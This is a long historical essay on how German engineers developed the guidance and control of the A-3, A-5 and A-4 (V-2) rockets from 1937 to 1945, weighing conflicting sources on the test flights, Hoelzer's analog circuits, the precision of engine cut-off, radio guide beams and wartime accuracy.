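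### Four launches in December 1937

The A-3 was the first German rocket with a loop of this kind. Kreiselgeräte, a Berlin company that made gyroscopes for ships, designed the system and tried to make it correct for sideways drift as well as steady the rocket. Three rate gyroscopes measured how fast the rocket was turning. In each one, a spring held the wheel, and the force on the spring showed the rate of turn. A separate platform, kept level by its own gyroscopes, carried two small weights on springs. The weights' movements showed whether the wind was pushing the rocket sideways, so that the control system could steer it back to its path. The combined signals moved four molybdenum-tungsten vanes in the exhaust.

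The system originated with Johannes Boykow, the technical head of Kreiselgeräte. According to RussianSpaceWeb, when von Braun first explained what he wanted from a gyroscope, Boykow replied that he had been preparing for such a call for years.

Crews launched the A-3s from the Greifswalder Oie, a small island near Peenemünde. The table combines the launch log in Weebau's *Aggregate-3 (A-3)* with Zak's account and the one in historian Michael Neufeld's biography *Von Braun* (2007).

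| Date | Equipment | Flight | Where it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December | Parachute | Parachute opened after 3 seconds and burned in the exhaust; engine stopped at 6.3 seconds | On the island, 300 m from the launch site |
| 6 December | Parachute | Almost identical | About 5 m from the shore |
| 8 December | Flare instead of parachute | Rocket turned into the wind; flare came out after 4 seconds | About 2 km out to sea |
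| 11 December | No parachute | Much like the third | In the sea |

The accounts differ on several details. Zak writes that the first rocket flew normally for about five seconds, not three. Weebau gives the third rocket's height as about 100 metres, while Neufeld writes that its engine stopped at 300 metres. The two heights may describe different moments in the flight. With thrust equal to twice its weight, an A-3 would climb 100 metres in 4.5 seconds, just after the flare came out, and 300 metres in 7.8 seconds. Fritz Mueller wrote that five A-3s flew, but the other accounts list only four.

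In 1962, Dornberger said that the "first successful launchings" of a radio-guided ballistic missile took place in 1937. The other accounts mention no such success. The A-3 used radio only to shut down its engine in an emergency, so he was probably thinking of the later A-5.

Some histories also blame engine failures, but on at least the first and third flights a safety device probably stopped the engine, as designed. Zak describes a device that shut the engine down when the rocket tilted too far, and according to Weebau's log, an automatic cut-out stopped the engine on both flights.

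The engineers first suspected the parachute, which had dragged the first two rockets over. They replaced it on the third flight, but the rocket still turned over, so the parachute was at most part of the problem. Moisture had also melted a green marker dye on the first rocket and short-circuited some contacts, but the second flew without the dye and failed in the same way.

Von Braun then wondered whether static electricity had released the parachutes. According to Neufeld, tests on an electrically insulated rocket at Kummersdorf gave this idea little support, and von Braun decided that roll was the cause. The parachute was set to open if the rocket rolled faster than six degrees a second. Nobody had noticed the roll during the flights because the rockets had no painted pattern, but it showed up in photographs. The A-4 test rockets later carried a chequered pattern. Ulmann explains that this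 let observers measure roll from the ground.

According to other accounts, the parachute came out when the gyroscope platform reached the end of its 30-degree range and toppled. To turn that far in three seconds, speeding up steadily from rest, the rocket would have had to be rolling at 20 degrees a second by the end. At a final rate of six degrees a second, it would have turned only 9 degrees. In either case, the vanes had failed to stop the roll.

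The third and fourth rockets turned into the wind, which roll does not explain. Later analysis found that the controls could not hold the A-3 against a side wind above 3.7 metres per second. After the first second of flight, such a wind would meet the rocket at about 20 degrees, and the fins would turn the nose towards it. The vanes were too weak and too slow to turn the nose back. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society also blames slow response.

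Accounts of the weather on 11 December conflict. Zak says the crew waited for a quiet day, to remove the effect of the wind, and still failed. Weebau says they launched in high winds. If Zak is right, the control system could not steady the rocket even in fairly calm air, and the wind only made the failure quicker.

Fritz Mueller, who had designed the system from Boykow's ideas, called its principle sound but too complex for the instruments of the time. As the designer, he had a reason to defend the principle, but later missiles did use stabilised platforms successfully. Zak reports that some of Boykow's associates had already questioned his solutions. Neufeld blames the failure on inexperience at both Kreiselgeräte and the rocket group.

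The parachute, the roll and the wind are probably all parts of the same explanation. Weak vanes and slow servos could not correct disturbances near the ground, and the gyroscopes then reached their limits or set off the parachute. The designers had also added equipment to correct the rocket's path before they had flown a rocket that could hold its heading.

### The A-5

In January 1938 Dornberger and von Braun decided to keep the A-3's engine, tanks and pressure system but give it a new body, new fins and new controls. Since they had already reserved the name A-4 for the large rocket, they called the new test vehicle the A-5. It carried no weapon and no scientific instruments.

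Zak writes that the new control system was expected to take 18 months to develop. It took slightly longer. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society dates the first launch of a full-size A-5 to 1 October 1939, nearly 22 months after the last A-3 launch. RussianSpaceWeb's *German research in the field of rocketry and space flight (1920-1945)* dates the first launches to the summer of 1938. That date may be for rockets without controls, which other histories say were launched late that year.

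This time the Army ordered control systems from three suppliers and compared them in flight. Kreiselgeräte's new system used a platform with three gyroscopes, with rate gyroscopes mounted above it for damping. Siemens's system, which used hydraulic servos, first flew on 24 April 1940, and Askania's followed six days later. All three could hold a heading and tilt the rocket on a fixed schedule.

The A-5 came down by parachute and could float for about two hours, so crews recovered many of the rockets and flew them again. They made up to 80 launches by October 1943. They could change one part of the control system between flights and see the effect, whereas the four A-3s had all been lost within a week.

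The engineers also replaced the metal vanes with graphite ones. Graphite does not melt at the temperature of the exhaust, and it is much lighter than tungsten, so the vanes are easier to turn quickly.

Neufeld estimates that the A-3's failure delayed the A-4 by at least a year. Von Braun had hoped to launch a ballistic missile by 1940. Work on the large engine and pumps continued, but neither was ready to fly in 1940.

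### Flying faster than sound

The A-5 also had to help settle whether a body with fins could fly steadily faster than sound. Experts had ruled this out when Dornberger's group set the requirement for the A-4.

The air's sideways force on a rocket acts as if it were concentrated at one point, the centre of pressure. A rocket flies like an arrow only if this point lies behind its centre of mass. Fins at the tail keep it there, but above the speed of sound they become less effective as the speed rises. A thin fin's lift at a given angle is proportional to 1/√(M² − 1), where M is the speed divided by the speed of sound. Between M = 1.5 and M = 4.5 it falls to about a quarter, while the lift on the pointed nose changes much less. The centre of pressure therefore moves forwards, towards the centre of mass.

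Larger fins correct this at high speed but turn the rocket more strongly into the wind at low speed. A designer needs measurements at both ends of the speed range to choose a fin size.

Zak reports that wind-tunnel tests revealed problems with the A-3's stability in July 1936, well before it flew. The designers changed its shape three times by the end of September, when tests confirmed that the third model's fins were stable. The A-3 never flew fast enough to check this. For the A-5, engineers tested new tails at low speeds in a Zeppelin company tunnel and in the small supersonic tunnel at Aachen.

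Wind tunnels of the time gave poor results near the speed of sound, because the air speeds up as it squeezes past the model and shock waves fill the passage. The group therefore also tested models in free flight. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society describes two types, both 63 inches (1.6 metres) long. One weighed 551 pounds (250 kilograms), nearly as much as solid iron of the same shape, and fell from an aircraft. The other weighed 103.6 pounds (47 kilograms) and had one of Hellmuth Walter's peroxide engines, which produced 265 pounds of thrust for 15 seconds.

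Without air resistance, a model dropped from 7,000 metres would reach 370 metres per second, slightly more than the speed of sound near the ground. Drag would have removed much of that margin, so the drops probably tested how the model behaved as it passed through the speed of sound, where wind tunnels were least reliable. The powered model would have reached only about 310 metres per second in a vertical climb, if its exhaust velocity was 1,100 metres per second and its 47-kilogram weight included fuel. The society dates the powered models to September 1938 and the drops to a year later, but in other accounts the drops came first.

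These tests produced a wider fin that curved outwards to leave room for the spreading exhaust, without the ring that had joined the A-3's fins. The A-4 used much the same fins. The A-5 cannot have gone far past the speed of sound, as its best range was only 18 kilometres. The strongest evidence against the old belief came from the A-4 flight of 3 October 1942, which reached about five times the speed of sound for its altitude before the engine cut off. The exhaust vanes then stopped working, so only the fins could keep the rocket nose-first as it came down through thick air.

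### Steering the A-4

The A-4's control system had to work in conditions that changed enormously in about a minute. Otto Müller wrote that speed and air density each varied by several orders of magnitude, and the distance between the centre of pressure and the centre of mass by a factor of ten. The fins therefore turned the rocket into line with varying force.

Müller's group found settings for the network and amplifier that worked from launch to cut-off, so they did not have to adjust the strength of the correction during flight. Müller wrote that keeping the settings fixed was extremely desirable for technical reasons. The exhaust vanes helped because they pushed almost equally hard at every height, since their force came from the engine's gas and not from the air outside.

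The group set the correction as strong as possible while leaving just enough damping. Calculations covering all the disturbances showed that the strongest possible correction gave the smallest sideways error. If wind had been the only disturbance, a weaker correction would have been better. A rocket without control veers into the wind, while one held tightly to its heading drifts sideways with it, so at some intermediate strength of correction wind has no effect on the sideways motion.

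The servos came from aircraft autopilots and had little power, which was a second reason for putting vanes in the exhaust. A rudder in the airstream has to work at every speed from zero upwards, and the point where the air pushes on it moves as the speed changes. When that point is far from the hinge, the servo needs much more torque to turn the rudder. Müller's group did not think it could develop a sufficiently balanced air rudder in the time available.

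A vane in the exhaust meets gas at an almost constant speed, so a designer can place the hinge close to the point where the force of the gas acts. But the exhaust burnt away the graphite vanes, which could shift that point during flight. After many trials the group found a shape that stayed nearly balanced until engine cut-off, even as the graphite burnt away. Even so, Müller judged that the poor servos had prevented "a really good yaw control circuit".

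The exhaust vanes sat close to the rocket's long axis, so they had little leverage against roll. The nozzle's mouth was about 37 centimetres from the axis, while the tips of the fins were about 1.8 metres from it. A small error in the angle of a fin could roll the rocket harder than the vanes could resist. The designers added small rudders to the fins, which moved together with the exhaust vanes, but these were still too weak. They then added separate trim tabs at the tail with their own control loop. This loop added up the roll error over time, so a small but persistent error gradually moved the tabs until they cancelled it. The tabs responded slowly, which made the roll control slightly less stable, though within acceptable limits.

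The same kind of loop also pitched the rocket over after its vertical launch. The system gradually changed the reference direction, and the vanes turned the rocket to follow. At first a signal tilted the gyroscope itself. Later a motor moved the electrical contact that read the gyroscope, which worked better. The correction was strong enough to keep the rocket within 3 degrees of the commanded direction.

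### How Hoelzer obtained the rate of turn

The A-3 and Kreiselgeräte's system for the A-5 had used separate gyroscopes to measure the rate of turn. Extra gyroscopes added weight, cost and maintenance to a weapon that would fly once. Helmut Hoelzer, an electrical engineer, derived the rate from the angle signal instead.

Hoelzer came to Peenemünde in the autumn of 1939 to work on steering by radio, soon after finishing his degree at Darmstadt. In 1935 he had thought of circuits that could differentiate and integrate a signal, according to *Helmut Hoelzer's Fully Electronic Analog Computer*, a web page that summarises a 1985 article by James Tomayko. The circuits were first used in the A-4.

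His method relied on the capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The current flowing into a capacitor is proportional to how quickly the voltage across it changes. Place a capacitor C side by side with a resistor R₁, and let the current through both flow on through a much smaller resistor R₂. If the gyroscope supplies a voltage U, the current through R₁ is U/R₁ and the current through the capacitor is C dU/dt. The voltage across R₂ is therefore close to

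(R₂/R₁) × (U + R₁C dU/dt)

The first term is the angle and the second is the rate of turn, and the values of R₁ and C set the balance between them. If R₁C is half a second, a rocket that is 2 degrees off course and still turning away at 4 degrees a second produces the same signal as a steady error of 4 degrees. If it is turning back at 4 degrees a second instead, the two terms cancel and the signal drops to zero. The system therefore stops pushing before the rocket gets back to its heading, which provides the damping the loop needs.

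The A-4 also needed the angular acceleration, probably because of the aircraft servo. Müller calls it a velocity servo, meaning that the signal set the vane's speed rather than its position. The vane's position is then the sum of the signal over time, so for the position to follow the angle and the rate, the signal has to contain the rate and the angular acceleration. A second circuit of the same kind, placed after the first, can supply the acceleration. Ulmann's control equation for the A-4 includes the angle, the rate and the acceleration, each with its own strength.

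Hoelzer recalled how the idea moved from radio steering to the gyroscopes. Von Braun asked him how he measured the rocket's sideways speed, and Hoelzer said he calculated it automatically instead of measuring it. Von Braun then asked whether he could do the same for angular acceleration and how long it would take. Hoelzer said it was nine o'clock and invited him to come back at six that evening, which von Braun took as a joke.

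**Amplifying the signal.** The network leaves only a small part of the original voltage, so the signal needs amplifying before it can drive a servo. Amplifiers for slowly changing voltages existed, but each stage magnified the small drift of the stage before it. This drift would have steered the rocket off course even when there was no error to correct.

Hoelzer avoided this by turning the slow signal into a rapidly alternating one, amplifying that, and converting it back. Alternating-current amplifiers can block a slow drift between stages while letting the signal through. Telephone and radio engineers already knew this kind of converter, called a ring modulator. Hoelzer built his with small copper-oxide diodes that Siemens had introduced in 1934, which were lighter, cheaper and tougher than vacuum tubes.

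The finished device, which the Germans called the *Mischgerät*, or mixing unit, consisted of five modules on a steel frame. It also combined signals for different movements. The yaw amplifiers received the roll signal as well, with its sign reversed for one of them, so the same two vanes turned together to correct yaw and in opposite directions to correct roll.

The standard A-4 steered with two free gyroscopes, one for yaw and roll and the other for pitch. The A-3 had used three rate gyroscopes in addition to those on its platform. Ulmann quotes Neufeld's statement that Hoelzer's work "really made a mass-produced guidance system possible". Ulmann applies this to the general-purpose computer Hoelzer developed from the same circuits, but it fits the mixing unit better, because the mixing unit flew in every rocket.

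The computer, which Hoelzer and an assistant built in 1941, was useful on the ground because it could solve the equations of the rocket's motion continuously, as changing voltages. In a later arrangement, the calculated motion drove a swinging table that carried real gyroscopes. Their signals went to a real mixing unit, and its output went back into the equations. Engineers could test control settings this way and find the bad ones in the laboratory, which was valuable when they had no radio measurements from rockets in flight.

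Hoelzer's superiors were slow to see the value of his work. One told him to stop playing with electrical toys and to have everything gone by morning. Hoelzer moved the equipment into a small windowless room, and his chief forgave him once it worked.

### Goddard's gyroscopes

Goddard had flown a rocket with a complete control loop years earlier. Fritz Mueller credits him with the first flight, in spring 1935, in which a gyroscope sensed a rocket's attitude and operated vanes in the exhaust. The rocket reached 4,800 feet (about 1,460 metres) and landed 2.5 miles (4 kilometres) away. Mueller had helped build the rival German system, so his view that Goddard was first carries some weight. He also wrote that Goddard had programmed the rocket to tip over into horizontal flight, but this is harder to believe because Goddard was trying to gain height.

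At that time the most advanced rocket the Germans had flown was the A-2, which had a rigid flywheel. They did not match Goddard's flight until October 1939, four and a half years later. They had worked through the problem from scratch, without most of Goddard's patents to consult.

Goddard's method was not yet dependable either. On 24 November 1937, ten days before the first A-3 launch, one of his rockets leaned over as it left its tower and fell 100 feet away, apparently because it had too little thrust. A rocket that starts slowly is exposed to wind, regardless of the instruments it carries.

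Kreiselgeräte's engineers already believed that a gyroscope and exhaust vanes could steer a rocket, so Goddard's success would only have confirmed it. They would still have needed vanes that could survive a minute in the A-4's exhaust and control settings for a rocket flying at five times the speed of sound. But his 1935 flight might have saved them time, because the rocket used a simpler system than the A-3's and kept its heading well enough to travel four kilometres.

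## Hitting a target at 250 kilometres

The A-4's engine ran for about one minute of a flight that lasted about five. Once the engine stopped, the vanes in its exhaust could no longer steer the rocket, which flew on like an artillery shell. Apart from the effect of the air on the way down, the rocket's speed, direction and position at cut-off determined where it would land.

Suppose the rocket is at height h, moving at speed v, at an angle θ above the horizontal. Without air resistance, and over a flat Earth, it lands at a further distance

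R = (v cos θ / g) × (v sin θ + √(v² sin² θ + 2gh))

At cut-off the A-4 was 28 kilometres up and moving at 1,500 metres per second, 47 degrees from the vertical, so θ was 43 degrees. The formula gives a free fall of 233 seconds over about 255 kilometres. The table shows how far the impact point moves when one of the inputs is slightly wrong.

| Error at cut-off | Shift in the point of impact |
|---|---|
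| Speed too high by one part in a thousand (1.5 m/s) | 460 m too far |
| Path one degree too steep | 410 m short |
| Path one degree too flat | 160 m too far |
| Rocket 100 m too far along its course | 100 m too far |
| Rocket 100 m too high | 90 m too far |
| Sideways speed of 1 m/s | 230 m to one side |

The A-4 flew with the angle of its path close to the one that gives the greatest range, and near that maximum small changes in angle have little effect on range. In *The control system of the V-2 rocket*, Otto Müller put the best angle at 49 degrees from the vertical. An error of one degree changed the range less than an error of 0.1 per cent in the speed, so range depended mostly on stopping the engine at the right moment.

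### Measuring speed during flight

The crew could not rely on the rocket equation to determine when to shut down the engine. An exhaust velocity 1 per cent higher or lower than expected would shift the impact by several kilometres, so burning a measured amount of propellant was far too imprecise. Something had to measure the speed during the flight and cut off the engine at a preset value.

Dornberger's group first expected to measure the rocket's speed and stop its engine by radio. Because of the Doppler effect, a receding rocket receives radio waves at a slightly lower frequency than the transmitter sends. At 1,500 metres per second the difference is five parts in a million, so measuring the speed to one part in a thousand meant measuring the frequency to five parts in a billion. Separate oscillators on the ground and in the rocket would have had to agree that closely. The engineers avoided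 this problem by having the rocket multiply the frequency it received and send the signal back. The ground station could then compare the returning wave with its own, and it radioed the order to stop the engine.

The alternative was to measure the speed on board with an integrating accelerometer, which adds up acceleration over time. The A-3 had measured acceleration with small weights on springs, but Mueller wrote that such instruments were not sensitive or accurate enough for later missiles.

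The device he developed for the A-4 used a gyroscope that its pivot deliberately held off balance. If the wheel's mass is m and its centre lies a distance d from the pivot, an acceleration a produces a twisting force of mad. A spinning wheel responds to a twist by turning slowly at right angles to it, a motion called precession, at a rate of mad/H, where H is the wheel's angular momentum. The total angle it has turned through is then

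(md/H) × (the sum of all the acceleration so far)

The angle through which the gyroscope has turned shows the speed without any calculation. When the gyroscope had turned far enough, it closed an electrical contact, which started the cut-off sequence. Mueller called the device very simple and reliable, and said that most A-4s flew with it.

The angle depends on the wheel's angular momentum, H, so an error of one part in a thousand in the wheel's speed produces the same proportional error in the reading. An accelerometer also cannot measure gravity, which pulls equally on the instrument and its frame. By cut-off the device had therefore added up about 2,050 metres per second, but the rocket was moving at only 1,500 because gravity had slowed it by 550. An instrument error of one part in a thousand therefore caused an error of about 2 metres per second in the rocket's speed, which moved the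 point of impact by more than 600 metres.

The crew could allow for gravity in advance, but only if the engine burnt for the expected time. If a slightly weak engine burnt for one second longer, gravity would slow the rocket by nearly 7 metres per second more than the setting allowed for. The rocket would fall more than a kilometre short, even though it had travelled a little further before cut-off. Measuring the real speed by radio avoided this error. Mueller wrote that engineers eventually solved the problem with instruments that calculated distance as well as speed.

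Theodor Buchhold and Carl Wagner developed another integrating accelerometer, which had almost no moving parts. It produced an electric current proportional to the acceleration and passed it through a chemical cell. The amount of chemical change in the cell depended on the total charge, and therefore on the speed. When the reaction was complete, the voltage across the cell jumped, which could trigger the cut-off.

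### Stopping the engine in two steps

An engine keeps pushing briefly after the cut-off signal because the valves take time to close and some propellant already past them still burns. The crew could allow for the average extra speed by setting the signal a little early, but the amount varied from one rocket to the next.

At the end of the burn, about 31 tons of thrust pushed a rocket that weighed under 5 tons, adding some 66 metres per second to its speed every second. If the valves closed a tenth of a second late, the rocket would land 2 kilometres beyond the target, nearly three times the error Dornberger had allowed in 1936.

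The engineers therefore reduced the thrust to a quarter just before cut-off. A delay of a tenth of a second in cut-off then shifted the point of impact by about 500 metres. Reducing the thrust was much easier than building large valves that always closed within a few hundredths of a second.

### Staying on course

The rocket had to fly in the right direction as well as the right distance, so the crew first had to point it at a target they could not see. They adjusted it on its table until the plate carrying the gyroscopes was level and one edge pointed at the target, which they checked with an optical instrument. An error of a tenth of a degree at this stage would move the impact point by about 440 metres.

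The gyroscopes then had to hold that direction. According to Otto Müller, the ones that the group accepted wandered by no more than 0.1 to 0.2 degrees a minute in the laboratory. The effect on the sideways error is:

- after one minute, the rocket points 0.1 to 0.2 degrees off course;
- at 1,500 metres per second, this gives a sideways speed of 2.6 to 5.2 metres per second;
- over a fall of 233 seconds, the rocket lands 600 to 1,200 metres to one side.

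The gyroscopes were no better than those in aircraft of the time, which drifted by about 10 degrees an hour, or 0.17 degrees a minute, according to Mueller. A pilot can correct an aircraft's gyroscope against a compass, but in the rocket, drift alone could use up the whole error allowance of 750 metres.

Drift was probably worse in flight. Drift caused by a slightly unbalanced gyroscope wheel grows with acceleration, and the acceleration acting on the A-4's instruments averaged about 3.5 times gravity. At that acceleration, the sideways error could reach 2 to 4 kilometres. Dornberger blamed the gyroscopes' drift for the rocket's failure to meet his requirement, and said that the Germans could not reduce the drift further at that stage of the war.

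Wind caused another error that the gyroscopes could not detect, because a rocket held to its heading still drifts sideways with the air. A rocket that left the atmosphere with a sideways speed of 5 metres per second would miss by more than a kilometre.

The guide beam corrected both faults. A transmitter on the ground marked a vertical plane through the launch site and the target. Such a system typically switches rapidly between two overlapping beams, one slightly to the left and one slightly to the right, and the two signals are equally strong on the plane. The receiver in the rocket produced a voltage that indicated how far the rocket had strayed to one side, and the control system steered it back with the same vanes. As with the correction for angle, the signal also had to include how fast the error was changing, or the rocket would have swung back and forth across the plane.

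By Mueller's figures, the beam reduced the sideways error to about 800 metres at a range of 200 kilometres. Dornberger put it at plus or minus one mile (1.6 kilometres). The beam did not drift because it was fixed to the ground, but it could steer the rocket only while the engine was running. It also did not correct errors in range.

### Did the rockets fired in the war use radio?

Accounts conflict on whether the A-4s fired at Britain and elsewhere used radio guidance. Arthur Bauer, who put Otto Müller's paper on the web, wrote that they did not, and he left out Müller's section on radio control for that reason. Dornberger said that a quarter of all the rockets were guided by a radio beam.

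Dungan, Straten and Lulof contradict Bauer in *SS Werfer Abteilung 500 in Hellendoorn / Dalfsen, Holland*. Their history of one firing unit, SS Battalion 500, describes how it used a guide beam to improve accuracy and how its radio troops moved with it from site to site. At Hessum, a village in the eastern Netherlands, the radio troops set up their equipment on a farm and the antenna in the meadows. *A4/V2 Mobile Firing Operations 1944-45* lists calculating the beam's position among the normal duties of a battery's radio group. These accounts rest partly on the memories of local people, but they agree with those of Dornberger and Mueller, who worked in the programme.

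Bauer was closer to the truth about cut-off, since most rockets measured their speed on board. His mistake about the beam is also understandable, because according to Dungan and colleagues the battalion fired at Antwerp and, on one day, Remagen in Germany, but never at Britain.

Dornberger's figure of a quarter, or about 940 of the 3,745 rockets he counted, may still be too high. Dungan and colleagues count 126 launches near Hellendoorn up to the end of December 1944 and 118 near Dalfsen in the following weeks. The battalion fired about 30 before that, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare. From 9 to 27 March 1945 it fired at most 11 rockets a day. Its total cannot have been much above 480, or about an eighth of all launches. Dornberger described a beam-riding unit that stayed near Zwolle for four months without being attacked, which closely matches this battalion.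 Unless other units also used the beam regularly, his figure is about twice the real one.

The battalion's attack on Remagen shows how accurately the beam could guide rockets to a small target. On 17 March 1945, after the German army had pulled its soldiers back about nine miles, the battalion fired eleven rockets from 130 miles (209 kilometres) away at the area around a bridge over the Rhine that American troops had captured. One landed about a kilometre from the bridge, another fell into the river, and a third landed about 40 kilometres away, near Cologne.

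### A platform that kept its direction

Peenemünde also worked on a guidance system that used no radio, so an enemy could not jam it. Its main part was a platform weighing about 100 pounds (45 kilograms), hung in rings so that the rocket could turn around it. Three gyroscopes kept the platform pointing in a fixed direction. When friction in the rings pushed on the platform, the gyroscope for that axis precessed and resisted with an equal force. Once the gyroscope had turned through a small angle, it closed a contact that switched on a motor to push the platform back. The platform trembled slightly as the motors switched on and off, but Otto Müller judged the movement negligible.

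The designers then mounted the accelerometers on this platform instead of on the rocket's body. The cut-off accelerometer could now measure acceleration along the same fixed direction that the radio station had used, so the two methods became equivalent in theory.

A second accelerometer measured sideways acceleration. Like a loudspeaker, it had a coil that could move inside a magnet. A contact switched the current on and off rapidly to hold the coil in place, and the average current was proportional to the acceleration. A network of capacitors added this up once to give sideways speed and again to give the distance from the intended course. This lateral integrator, as Müller called it, fed its signal to the mixing unit in place of the signal from the guide beam.

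The integrator would have failed if mounted on the body of the rocket. With the engine accelerating the rocket at over 60 metres per second squared, a tilt of one degree would have produced a false sideways reading of more than 1 metre per second squared. Mounting the integrator on the platform reduced this error, but if the platform drifted, the integrator still steered the rocket along the wrong course. It could correct for wind and uneven thrust, which the two free gyroscopes could not, but only the radio beam could correct for the platform's drift.

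Müller gives probable errors for test firings with the platform but without the lateral integrator. Half of the rockets landed within 3.4 kilometres of the right range, and half within 2.7 kilometres of the right line. He notes that only a few rockets were available. The group tried the lateral integrator once, and the rocket landed 0.5 kilometres to one side. This is weak evidence that the integrator helped, since a rocket without it had about one chance in ten of landing that close to the line.

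### How far the rockets missed

The table compares these results with the requirement. Mueller's figures are for a range of 200 kilometres. The shares in Müller's row are based on an assumed range of 250 kilometres, because he did not give the distance.

| Rocket | Typical miss | Share of range |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement of 1936 | at most 0.75 km | 0.3% |
| Standard A-4, two free gyroscopes (Mueller) | 5 km in any direction | 2.5% |
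| Standard A-4 with guide beam (Mueller) | 0.8 km sideways | 0.4% |
| Platform, tests (Mueller) | 4.2 km in range, 2.4 km sideways | 2.1% and 1.2% |
| Platform, tests (Müller) | 3.4 km in range, 2.7 km sideways | 1.4% and 1.1% |

Müller's two error figures together imply that half of the rockets fell within about 5.3 kilometres of the target, hardly different from the standard rocket. The platform was more advanced, but these firings do not show that it was more accurate. Its range error was larger than its sideways error, so gyroscope drift cannot have been the only cause. A miss of 3.4 kilometres in range corresponds to a speed error of about 11 metres per second at cut-off, seven times the error Dornberger's group had allowed.

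Dornberger's figures for the war include failures of every kind. He said that 74 per cent of the rockets fell within "a target circle of 18 miles" (29 kilometres), and "from these 44 per cent within a six mile circle" (10 kilometres). He did not say whether the distances were radii or diameters, or whether the 44 per cent applied to all rockets or only to the 74 per cent. He also gave no source, and the crews could not inspect craters in enemy territory.

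If he meant diameters, and the 44 per cent refers to all rockets, then half fell within about 5.3 kilometres, which agrees with Mueller. But a scatter that narrow would have put over 99 per cent inside the larger circle, and a quarter of the rockets missed it, most of them probably because they broke up or went out of control. If he meant radii, the typical miss was roughly twice as large. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *V-2 with Meillerwagen* gives an average miss of over nine miles (14 kilometres), but this figure includes the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft, and a few very wide misses raise an average a great deal.

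On any of these readings, the typical miss was at least five times what Dornberger had asked for in 1936. The number of rockets needed to hit a small target grows with the square of the miss, so a miss of 5 kilometres instead of 0.75 requires over forty times as many. The A-4 could therefore only threaten large cities. According to Weapons and Warfare, when one unit moved out of range of London in autumn 1944, it fired about 43 rockets at the area around Norwich, a much smaller city, and killed one person.

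### From the theorists to the intercontinental missile

The theorists had contributed little to any of this. Gunners had long known how a shell falls, and Tsiolkovskiy had foreseen gyroscopes and an automatic regulator. But none of the three theorists had asked how precise a rocket's speed must be at cut-off, which determines the instruments it needs. The calculation was already possible in 1903. German engineers took from 1936 to 1942 to build the instruments, which still fell well short of the required precision.

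Hitting the target is much harder at greater range. For a missile that flies 5,500 nautical miles (about 10,200 kilometres), a velocity error of 1 metre per second moves the impact by some 6 kilometres, about twenty times as far as for the A-4. With an A-4 instrument accurate to one part in a thousand, such a missile would miss by around 45 kilometres.

The nuclear warhead changed how accurate a missile had to be. An article on Weapons and Warfare argues that the German missile came "too early" because Peenemünde had neither the warhead nor the electronics to make it effective. After the hydrogen bomb, an American committee led by the mathematician John von Neumann concluded that a missile could carry a nuclear warhead between continents with "sufficient accuracy", according to Force India's *How one man’s vision and determination led to unexpected breakthrough*.

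Engineers gained that accuracy by improving the same kinds of instrument. Mueller, who by then worked for the US Army, listed the faults of the wartime versions. Their ball bearings had far too much friction, though it was small by industrial standards, and acceleration bent the rings that held the platform and shifted its centre of gravity. By the late 1950s his colleagues were supporting gyroscopes on a film of air instead of ball bearings.

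*Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1993) traces American missile guidance from weapon to weapon and attributes its progress to institutions, pressures and politics rather than to unstoppable momentum. MIT OpenCourseWare's reading guide to the book highlights the "problem of the vertical". An instrument inside a moving vehicle cannot tell gravity from its own acceleration, so it seems unable to find which way is down. Experts first treated this as a physical impossibility and later as a technical difficulty. The A-4 had avoided most of the problem because its crew levelled the gyroscopes on the ground and its engine ran for only a minute.

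The Atlas had two guidance systems, one that combined radio with on-board instruments and one entirely on board. A technical report on its D version, *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System*, estimated that causes outside the guidance system, including uncertainty in the engine's cut-off, would spread the impacts by about half a nautical mile (0.9 kilometres). It added that this spread would matter only where the guidance error was about as small. By 1960, engineers were calculating misses close to Dornberger's 750 metres, at up to sixty times his range.

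## Testing the whole machine and building it in quantity

By the beginning of 1942 the group at Peenemünde had an engine that could run for a minute, pumps that could feed it and a control system that had worked on the A-5. The workshops finished the first complete A-4 on 25 February. While it stood fully fuelled at its test stand, it slipped out of its collar, fell two metres and smashed three of its four fins. The crew repaired it, then scrapped it after an engine test in March ended in an explosion.

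### Thirteen months over the Baltic

The second A-4 took off on 13 June 1942 in front of Albert Speer, the armaments minister. A gyroscope that measured roll failed almost at once, and the rocket began to spin. Then the propellant feed failed, the engine stopped after 36 seconds, and the rocket tumbled into the sea about a kilometre from the launch site. On 16 August another rocket's engine ran for 45 seconds, but the nose broke off and the rocket came down less than nine kilometres away.

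Spaceline's *History of Rocketry Chapter 4* calls the August rocket the first guided missile to fly faster than sound. The June rocket may have done so already, although it was out of control. An A-4 at full power passes the speed of sound after about 25 seconds, according to the rocket equation.

The third launch, on 3 October 1942, produced the first long flight. The engine ran for 58 seconds, and the rocket climbed to between 85 and 90 kilometres and landed 190 kilometres away. Spaceline describes the flight as meeting the initial performance criteria, but the range was only three-quarters of the 251 kilometres that Dornberger asked for. A fault in the steering programme made the climb too steep. The rocket was probably also slower than the 1,500 metres per second that Schulze lists. Without air resistance, that height and range fit a speed of about 1,300 metres per second at engine cut-off.

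The next nine months were much less impressive. The table groups the launches, including attempts in which the rocket exploded before it rose.

| Period | Launches | Flew more than 180 km | Some recorded faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–December 1942 | 7 | 1 | Nose broke off; exhaust vanes lost; hydrogen peroxide exploded |
| January–March 1943 | 7 | 1 | Explosion on ignition; fire in the tail; tumbling |
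| April–June 1943 | 15 | at least 10 | Engine stopped early; explosion after 75 seconds |
| 1–9 July 1943 | 3 | 0 | Engine stopped at lift-off, twice; rocket fell on a pump building |

Dornberger remembered four explosions in a row on the launching pad in July 1943. Launch records list only three crashes at the site that month, so he may have counted a rocket that fell on the neighbouring airfield on 29 June. On 7 July he and von Braun showed Hitler a film of the October flight, and two days later two rockets crashed beside their launch site.

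Almost every system had failed by then. On two flights even the engine's shutdown switch failed, and the engine kept burning. Most of these parts had worked before, on a test stand or in an earlier rocket.

### How small risks multiply

Suppose a rocket has 1,000 parts whose failure would destroy it. Each part works on 999 flights out of 1,000, and no part's failure affects any other. The rocket survives only if every part works, so its chance of success is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

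0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a rocket had 1,000 essential parts, each failing independently about once in 1,000 flights, nearly two rockets in three would be lost. Yet an engineer who tested any one of those parts a hundred times would probably never see it fail. For only one rocket in ten to be lost, each part would have to fail no more than about once in 9,500 flights. Showing that for a single part, with 95 per cent confidence, would take some 28,000 trials without a failure.

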